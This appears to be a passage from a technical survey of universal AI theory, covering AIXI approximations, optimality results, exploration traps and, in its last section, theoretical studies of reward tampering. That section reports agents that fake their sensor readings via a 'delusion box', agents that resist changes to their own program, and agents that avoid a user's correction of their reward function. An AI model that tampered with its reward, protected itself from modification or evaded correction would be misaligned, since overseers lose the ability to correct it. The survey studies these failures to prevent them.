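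The search spends most of its samples on promising actions. At a point it has visited before, with history $h$ and $m$ steps to go, it picks the action $a$ with the highest score

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the action's average return so far, scaled by the range of possible rewards, $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, since $T$ counts visits. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the search has tried one action 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next. With enough samples, the estimates converge to those of exhaustive planning.

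### Guarantees within the class

Veness and colleagues' theorem on prediction covers any Bayesian mixture $\xi$, even one that leaves out the true environment $\mu$. The expected squared errors of its predictions, added up over $n$ cycles, come to at most

$$\min_{\rho}\left\{\ln\frac{1}{w(\rho)}+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\right\}$$

Here $w(\rho)$ is the prior weight of a candidate environment $\rho$, and $D_n$ is the KL divergence over those cycles, measured with natural logarithms. The bound is low if some candidate has a reasonable weight and predicts nearly as well as the true environment. If a tree of the permitted depth describes the environment, the total error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero.

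A second theorem covers the value of a policy. Take the simplest case, in which a percept is a single bit and a tree with $L$ leaves and a description of $\Gamma$ bits generates it. Over a lifetime of $b\ge L$ cycles, with planning $H$ steps ahead and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, the squared errors in value add up to an expected total of at most

$$2H^3r_{\max}^2\left[\Gamma+L\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{b}{L}+1\right)\right]$$

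Suppose the tree has three leaves and a 5-bit description, rewards are 0 or 1, and the horizon is four steps, so values lie between 0 and 4. Over 3,000 cycles, the bound allows a typical error of about 1, which is a weak guarantee. Over 3 million cycles, it allows about 0.04.

Neither theorem shows that the agent acts well. To show this, Veness and colleagues also assume that no mistake is permanent. They then prove that an agent that plans exactly can, given a long enough life, bring its average reward arbitrarily close to the best possible. They admit that their argument for extending this result to MC-AIXI-CTW is not completely rigorous.

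### Eight small problems and Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and one large one, without telling it the rules. The agent first learned while taking many random actions. They then switched these off and averaged its reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience and search time the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on the small problems. The last column shows the score with a simpler planner, which samples futures for each possible first action but chooses all later actions at random.

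| Problem | Cycles of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
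| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker uses three cards and one-chip bets, but players can still gain by bluffing. The opponent played an equilibrium strategy, which limited the agent to average winnings of at most 1/18 per round. The agent reached that level, but only after five million cycles.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors, which breaks even against random play, and switch to paper for one round after each loss to rock. This strategy averages 0.25 per round, which is exactly what the agent scored.

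Looking several steps ahead made a large difference only in the extended tiger problem. In this problem, the agent loses 100 points if it opens the door hiding a tiger and gains 30 if it opens the other, which hides gold. Listening loses it one point and gives the right answer 85% of the time, but only while the agent is sitting, and it must stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner scored about as badly as an agent that only listens. In most of the other problems it did nearly as well as the full search, and Veness and colleagues concluded that these problems depend more on an accurate model than on deep planning.

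The large problem was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent could see only the walls next to it, food and ghosts in a direct line of sight, whether food was nearby, and whether a power pill was in effect. Nobody knows the best possible score. With 500 samples per move, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its play improved with both more experience and more search.

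On the small problems, MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. In 2012, Hutter called the work a practical breakthrough and stressed that the same agent had learned all these games without any domain knowledge. The agent wasn't given the rules, but Veness and colleagues chose its memory length, planning horizon and rate of random actions separately for each game. Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW needs the random actions, because it plans only 2 to 12 steps ahead and doesn't count any benefit of exploring that comes later.

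### Generality or speed

AIXI*tl* still uses the universal prior to judge value, and raising its limits can only raise its ratings. However, it excludes programs that cannot prove their ratings, and it has no prospect of running on a real computer. MC-AIXI-CTW retains AIXI's Bayesian learning, preference for simplicity and planning by expected reward, but leaves out most of AIXI's hypotheses. Its predictions are therefore guaranteed to be accurate only if a tree of limited depth describes the environment well.

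A short program can print the binary digits of pi, for example, so AIXI would soon predict them almost perfectly. A tree that uses only the last 96 bits would keep getting about half of them wrong, as if they were coin tosses. More search time brings MC-AIXI-CTW closer to the best plan for its own mixture, but doesn't add missing hypotheses such as the pi program. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. Researchers later trained neural networks to approximate a much broader mixture.

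### Later tests

Few people followed up these experiments. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) knew of no other substantial tests of AIXI, and of none of its variants. They built an open-source program to compare such agents in small grid worlds. The thesis behind the work, *AIXIjs* (2017), describes it in more detail. An agent sees only which of the four neighbouring squares are walls. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting a wall, and some squares give 100 points at random. These squares look the same as empty ones, so the agent has to find the one that gives points most often by trial and then stay there.

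Some of the agents in the comparison seek knowledge instead of reward, and their behavior depends on how knowledge is defined. Two of them get utility from any percept they had considered improbable. This leads them to explore in a predictable world, but in a noisy one they can get the same utility by watching random events. A third agent gets utility only from reducing its uncertainty about which environment it is in, so it gains nothing from watching noise that doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

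In the most recent comparison, *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether an agent like this needs to model its environment. Their agent, AIQI-CTW, uses context-tree weighting to directly predict the total reward over the next few steps after each action. It picks the action with the highest predicted total and occasionally acts at random. It acts much faster than MC-AIXI-CTW because it needs no tree search. Given the same computing time, it outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each.

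Kim and Lee kept that computing time short. MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000 cycles, while AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000. MC-AIXI-CTW had originally needed 25,000 cycles to do well on the grid and five million to do well at Kuhn poker. On the grid, it also had 40 samples per move instead of 500. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computing.

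## 2010–2026: In what sense AIXI is optimal

MC-AIXI-CTW and its successors fall short of AIXI, but that counts against them only if AIXI itself acts well. The strictest test would be to earn as much in every environment as an agent that knew the environment in advance. No agent can pass this test, as two environments show. In the first, turning left on the first step brings a reward of 1 forever and turning right brings 0 forever. In the second, these rewards are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it gets 0 forever in one of them.

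By 2007, Hutter had therefore claimed weaker kinds of optimality for AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the earlier two-environment case, the first action yields 0.5 in both environments, and the second yields 0.4 in one and 1 in the other. Each does better than the other in one environment, so both are Pareto optimal. An action that yielded 0.3 and 0.9 would not be, because the second action yields more in both.

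Balanced Pareto optimality asks for more, namely the highest average value when each environment counts in proportion to its prior weight. With Shane Legg, Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi$$

AIXI has the highest possible intelligence score by definition, because it is defined to maximize that score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that Pareto optimality is trivial and that the intelligence score depends on the choice of universal machine. The first sign of a problem had appeared in 2010 and concerned exploration.

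### Giving up too soon

A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value eventually approaches the best value achievable from the agent's current situation. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it can stop exploring too soon.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of how this happens. One action always yields 0.5. The other yields 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always yielding 0, and probability $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each possible $i$, which is 1/4 for $i=0$. The discount factor is 0.9, so getting 0 for one step and then returning to the safe action is worth 0.45.

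At the start, one try is clearly worthwhile. Its value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for playing safe. Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every $i$ up to 100 and leaves a probability of only 1/103 that the action will ever pay. Another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455$$

The agent therefore never tries the action again. If the action starts to yield reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on.

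More computing power would not help the agent, since it has not miscalculated. MC-AIXI-CTW also undervalues exploring, but it does so because its planning horizon is short, so more computing power would help it.

### Priors that can justify anything

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is Pareto optimal only in a sense that holds for every policy, including one that always does nothing. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Any rival that differs from a given policy must act differently at some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the given policy does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot rule out the given policy's Pareto optimality.

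The weighted average ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the universal machine. This hardly matters for prediction, because switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant, which depends on how long a program one machine needs to imitate the other. Leike and Hutter used two deliberately bad priors to show that no such bound applies to AIXI's behaviour.

The indifference prior is for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and has two actions. The prior's machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a list of instructions, one per step, to swap the two actions or leave them alone. It then runs the rest of the program on the resulting actions. All $2^m$ lists are equally long and so have equal weight. Every sequence of actions therefore leads to the same mixture of outcomes when averaged over the lists. AIXI is indifferent between its actions for its whole life,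 and what it does depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is artificial, because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and a longer-lived agent would need a different machine.

The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. It takes any computable policy, called the dogma, and puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the dogma, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Suppose the agent gives this environment a probability of 0.99 and earns 0.1 a step by obeying. Deviating yields nothing with probability 0.99 and at most 1 a step otherwise, so its expected reward is at most 0.01 a step. The agent therefore obeys, even if another action would actually earn it 1 a step.

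Experience cannot change its mind. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same percepts, so their probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01. In general, Leike and Hutter give the threat a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so that

$$V(\text{deviate})\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon<V(\text{obey})$$

whenever obeying is worth more than $\varepsilon$. The agent can break away only when it expects so little from the dogma that it has almost nothing to lose.

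For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run any program written for the original machine. It therefore predicts nearly as well, but AIXI can act very badly when it relies on it. In a bit-prediction task where the dogma gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns 1/3 per bit, while random guessing earns 1/2. In a choice between slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any slot machine that pays something.

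One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward. It predicts bits well despite the dogmatic prior, because a threat about the distant future cannot deter it. If an agent's planning horizon grows without limit, the influence of its prior also fades in environments where it sees the full state and can always get from any state to any other. A Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal there.

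The same constructions undermine the intelligence score. An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the ordinary machine sets the weights. Someone who knows AIXI's first action can also make it score almost nothing by choosing a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever. With a suitable machine setting the weights, a policy of doing nothing comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest score.

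One response is to choose a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by searching for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that the choice of reference machine is then arbitrary too.

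### An upper bound, given the weights

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still described AIXI as "the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence". They specify that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment.

This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's results. Each universal machine defines its own scale, and the AIXI built on that machine scores highest on it but may score near the bottom of another machine's scale. The upper bound therefore limits what any agent can score for a given choice of weights, but it does not show that AIXI would do well in our world.

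Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, though they note that theorists often call it irrelevant in the limit because any universal machine can simulate any other by adding a fixed length to the program. That argument is good for prediction, but seven bits are enough to ruin AIXI's actions. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate predictor or agent on it. Against a dogmatic prior, the kind of data would matter. If the agent could treat recorded actions as its own, a single record of someone deviating and still earning rewards would refute the threat, which no number of records of obedience could do.

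AIXI's high score carries over to computable agents with a measurable loss. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent following a table of AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps scores almost as well as AIXI. With the earlier 459-step horizon, its score is within 0.01 of AIXI's. With two possible percepts at each step, the table has about $10^{138}$ entries. The table exists mathematically, but filling it in would require knowing what AIXI does.

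### Degrees of incomputability

Leike and Hutter prove that no choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable. Suppose some program did calculate AIXI's actions. Then there would be a computable environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 for as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives reward 1 forever once it does anything else. AIXI would follow the program and earn nothing. Since AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, its expected reward would fall towards zero. But this environment has a fixed positive weight in the prior, and the evidence always fits it, so its weight never drops below the starting value. The expected reward from deviating would therefore always be at least that starting weight. Eventually AIXI would prefer to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it follows the program.

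Incomputability comes in degrees. The halting oracle described earlier is the first level. A second-level oracle determines whether programs that use a first-level oracle halt, and so on. A quantity is limit-computable if a first-level oracle is enough to compute it. The table gives the level that Leike and Hutter proved sufficient for each version of the agent.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
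|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original value, endless future | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, original value, fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, revised value | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 1 | 0 |

Requiring only epsilon-optimal choices lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to recognize exact ties between actions. It estimates each action's value to within half of epsilon and takes the action with the highest estimate. Epsilon can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate.

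For an agent with an endless future, the remaining difference comes from how value is defined. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, which one can think of as the world ending. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without any further reward. Under the original definition, the first action is worth nothing, so the agent takes the second. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received before the end. It is also easier to approximate, because a program can add up rewards as it finds them without having to establish that a future never ends, which no finite calculation can do.

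Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not limit computable applies to the original definition with an endless future, and only to certain universal machines. On those machines, even an epsilon-optimal choice is not limit computable. Under the revised definition, an epsilon-optimal AIXI is limit computable on every universal machine. The last row of the table suggests that most of the difficulty comes from the agent not knowing its environment, because once it does, an ordinary program can find an epsilon-optimal action.

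### When memory is unreliable

All these results assume that the agent remembers its entire history correctly, but the environment can alter an embedded agent's memory. Orseau and Ring warn in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent that does not recognize this possibility may tend towards very risky behaviour.

In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring extend the theory to agents whose memory the environment can alter. They show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. For example, suppose a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look the same and the driver forgets having passed the first. Any fixed rule fails because it does the same thing at both junctions, while tossing a coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver with a reliable memory would not need to act randomly.

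Orseau and Ring also found that it is hard to get guarantees about whether an agent can trust its memories, even with infinite computing power. The difficulty arises because the agent is embedded in its environment, so it affects both ideal and bounded agents.

### Exploring on purpose

Leike and Hutter argue that AIXI depends on its prior because of discounting. The agent has to start collecting reward before it has learned much, so it relies on its prior and never explores enough to correct it. The natural fix is to make the agent explore more.

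Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, do this with a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems:

1. Draw one environment at random, according to the agent's current beliefs.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until the horizon beyond which discounted rewards barely matter.
3. Update the beliefs and draw again.

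The probability of the true environment never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. The method also overcomes a dogmatic prior. With the numbers above, about one draw in a hundred is an environment without the threat. If the best policy for that environment deviates from the dogma and the agent survives, its survival refutes the threat.

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment in its class. This is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1. Thompson sampling can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer. In one of their examples, a better route might open at some unknown time, and the agent keeps going back to check whether it has. Another standard, weak asymptotic optimality, requires only that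 the gap's average over time goes to zero. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling meets this standard, but Cohen and colleagues list it among the agents that do.

An agent can lose a lot of reward by exploring. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.995, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever and loses only 0.5 over 100 pulls. Thompson sampling tries the others until it finds the one that gives 1, which takes about 50 pulls and loses about 50 in reward.

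Guarantees about total reward since the beginning are harder to prove. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent has received since the start and what the best informed policy would have received. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero under mild conditions on discounting, but the proof also requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it can't, one early mistake can reduce its reward on every later step.

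### Having to try everything

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best performance still possible from its current situation. An agent in a trap where every action yields zero reward meets the standard, because no agent could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues proved that agents must also look for such traps to meet the standard.

An asymptotically optimal agent must try every finite, computable course of action again and again, as long as the chance keeps arising. Suppose it stopped trying one of them after $n$ tries. Some computable environment is identical to the real one except that try number $n+1$ would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it would never make that try in either. In the second environment it would always miss a nearly perfect future, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

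The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent already receiving them would have nothing to gain. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. They add that existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even in environments where this assumption fails.

If one of these courses of action might destroy the agent, repeated attempts will eventually do so unless the opportunity disappears. With a 1% risk each time, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it no longer has any way to destroy itself, because a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost a great deal of ordinary ability. So, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem doesn't give a time by which this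 happens, and a slightly weaker version holds for weak asymptotic optimality.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. This makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more sensible, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable.

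This dilemma does not depend on limited computation. Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal if its discounting is roughly geometric, weighs every computable environment as AIXI does, and it still has to jump.

Cohen and colleagues propose giving up the standard instead. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it may let a mentor choose its actions, and otherwise it maximizes expected reward. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking for help goes to zero. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is among Mentee's hypotheses and that Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded. Exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and Mentee may never discover a good strategy that the mentor would not try.

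### Optimality without a model

The AIQI-CTW program described earlier approximates an ideal agent called AIQI, which also has no model of its environment. Kim and Lee proved that, for any epsilon, one can set up AIQI so that, with probability 1, its value eventually comes within epsilon of the best achievable and stays there. AIXI cannot meet this guarantee for an epsilon below 1/4, because it acts without randomness, and Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no such agent can.

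AIQI does this by acting at random at a small fixed rate. For an epsilon of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, Kim and Lee's conditions allow one random action in 10,000. The agent must predict its total reward over 917 steps, in increments of 0.0001. Because it learns each total only after those steps are over, it rotates through 1,307 predictors, each predicting once every 1,307 steps. Kim and Lee also proved that AIQI eventually comes within epsilon of the best expected reward under AIXI's own mixture, so this kind of optimality does not require an explicit model of the world. They used the same technique to repair an earlier proof about Self-AIXI, an agent that models its own policy as well as its environment, after adding random actions to the agent.

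AIQI needs an unusual grain of truth, in that its hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own future rewards. That distribution depends on its later choices, which depend in turn on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that themselves use the device. The guarantee covers AIQI-CTW only if its prediction trees happen to contain the true distribution.

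AIXI still has one advantage over AIQI when an agent takes over after watching someone else act. If some policy can learn from that experience to act optimally in every environment under consideration, AIXI can too. AIQI may not, because it learns how valuable each action was when followed by the other agent's choices, and that value may be quite different from the action's value when followed by good choices.

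AIQI does not avoid traps either, because it never stops taking some actions at random. With two available actions and the settings above, it has at least a one in 400 million chance of taking any given pair of consecutive actions at each opportunity. If one such pair leads into a trap, AIQI will eventually take it, provided it keeps getting the opportunity.

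## 2011–2022: Tampering with reward in theory

Theorems about optimality treat reward as the measure of success. But a real robot receives its reward as a number sent over a wire, and if it can tamper with the wire, it can raise the number without achieving anything else. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading. The second name comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which rats with a wire connected to the pleasure centre of their brains kept activating it and neglected to eat.

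### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program that the box runs on whatever the world sends back. The agent sees only the program's output. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent has to discover that the box can do anything else.

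Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but get utility from different things:

| Agent | Source of utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
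| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Mostly leaves it alone |

Suppose the first agent believes with probability $P$ that it has such a box, and expects an average reward of $r$ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau make the comparison as unfavourable to the box as possible. If there is no box, they assume that trying to use one earns nothing and that not trying earns the maximum of 1. Using the box is then worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $Pr+(1-P)$. The agent uses the box once

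$$P>Pr+(1-P),\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

For $r=0.5$ the threshold is two thirds, and for $r=0.9$ it is about 0.91, so an agent that already earns a lot needs to be surer that the box exists. The real threshold may be lower. If the agent expects 0.5 from leaving the box alone whether or not the box exists, it switches at $P=0.5$.

This step does not need unlimited computing power, because any agent with these beliefs that picks the action with the higher expected reward will do the same. It does need exploration. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary, but AIXI may not explore that much. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for the policy of leaving the box alone, it will follow that policy for as long as doing so earns a modest reward. So even with unlimited computing power, whether AIXI tampers depends on its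 prior.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower $P$. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if faking success takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent tampers because it can learn that it has a box long before it learns how the rest of the world works. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities by weight. If all the environments with a box have a combined prior weight of $2^{-10}$, and the true one has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent needs about 10 errors to learn that it has a box and about 1,000 to identify its environment.

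The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from reading the output of its own program, because that output cannot help it distinguish between environments that contain a box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But most people who build an agent want it to do something other than learn.

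### Staying alive to collect

The agents described so far cannot die. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, and introduced a survival agent for comparison. At each step, the survival agent gets a utility of 1 if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest case, the only other program the agent can end up with is a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The reward-maximizing agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step while it keeps its own program, but gets 0 if it loses that program. Its reward therefore always equals the survival agent's utility, and since both agents look equally far ahead, they act alike.

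Once its reward is at the maximum of 1 per step, the reinforcement-learning agent can gain only by surviving longer. If it has a 1% chance of losing its program at each step, its expected total reward over the next 100 steps is about 63. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises that to about 95. The agent can still watch for danger because it uses the box to change only the reward, leaving the rest of each observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they can't watch for danger while using the box, though the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place first.

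This step depends on idealization more than any other in the argument. The two agents match only if both already know their environment and choose optimally, and their programs run on an infinitely fast device outside the environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of agents that have to learn. But they also argue that a learning survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, for the same reason AIXI does, and so may never find the best protection. A bounded agent might well find the box but fail to guard it.

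### Utility from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a remedy that would suit agents with ordinary goals. He used his own dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy, based on his model of the world rather than on what he could see. A faked view of happy dogs would not serve his purpose, because it would make that model less accurate.

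An agent can do the same in two steps. It first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states $z$ that the model says the world may have gone through, weighted by their probability:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

One of Hibbard's examples works like a visible switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then resets at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it replaces its sensor readings with made-up ones, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves its sensors alone.

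For the remedy to work, the designer has to describe the switch, or "John Smith's health", before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match exactly one thing in the model it eventually learns. The agent also needs a training period, with a separate goal of learning, that is long enough to get the model right. Finally, the environment has to remain partly unpredictable, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world no longer needs its sensors and so has no reason to keep them accurate. Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof.

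Hibbard's argument does not assume unlimited computing power. It replaces AIXI's incomputable mixture with a single finite model, which makes the utility computable, though Hibbard thought in 2012 that even approximations of this kind needed too much computation for real agents. Exploration matters more for this agent than for one offered the delusion box, because exploring too little may leave it with a poor model and lead it to pursue the wrong thing, while an agent that never finds the box only fails to tamper.

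### The reward function and its inputs

The delusion box changes what the agent observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from tampering with the reward function, the program that in a typical system turns information about the world into a reward. An agent can tamper with the function by, for example, installing its own "update" to it, or with the function's inputs by, for example, holding a picture in front of a camera. An agent can also exploit a badly designed reward function without tampering with it or its inputs, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

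Their example of the first kind is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At step $t$ its reward is

$$R_t=\theta^{D}_t\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta^{R}_t\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where each $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the function starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on a certain square. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area it gets 3 per step, while the settings that the user wanted would give it −1.

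At step $k$, a current-reward-function agent judges every future state $S_t$ by the reward function it has at that step. It maximizes the sum of $R(S_t;\theta_k)$, whereas an ordinary agent maximizes the sum of $R(S_t;\theta_t)$. It therefore sees no benefit in flipping a setting, since it judges the result by its present settings. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of such an agent to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

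The user may still change the settings, and the agent's response depends on whether it plans for that. If it does, it foresees that it would stop collecting rocks once the settings were corrected. That would be a loss by its present settings, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that instead plans as if its present settings would govern all its future choices has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings itself, so it accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. Designers therefore have to decide whether they care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to correct it.

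Both versions must assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both must also assume that the function judges only the state of the world, not the agent's future reward functions. The version that plans for changes needs a third assumption, that the agent's reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction to see what the user does.

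Everitt and colleagues derive these results by tracing which variables can influence which others, so the results hold however capable the agent is. But they show only that the agent has no incentive to tamper as a means to more reward, and a bounded agent could still tamper by mistake.

An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function can still tamper with that function's inputs. If it can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens, the current function will count them as diamonds. To address this, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea and apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs. An agent that has just covered its own lens with pictures knows that they are pictures, so the function would not count them as diamonds.

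The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the model encodes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. If an agent keeps retraining its model, its reward function therefore has to adapt to changes in the encoding. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done its task, since its beliefs can't contain information that its history lacks.

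### What the reward is about

These remedies all require designers to build the agent in a particular way. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it gets would probably tamper with them.

Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number that the camera sees. The two have always been equal, so its experience fits both explanations. It can find out which is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera,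 and its reward will then be the number on the paper.

Getting from there to tampering takes several assumptions. Cohen gives the first five in the interview, and a summary of the paper, Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, includes the last:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
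3. It does not start out thinking that the camera hypothesis is far less likely than the box hypothesis.
4. Testing is cheap.
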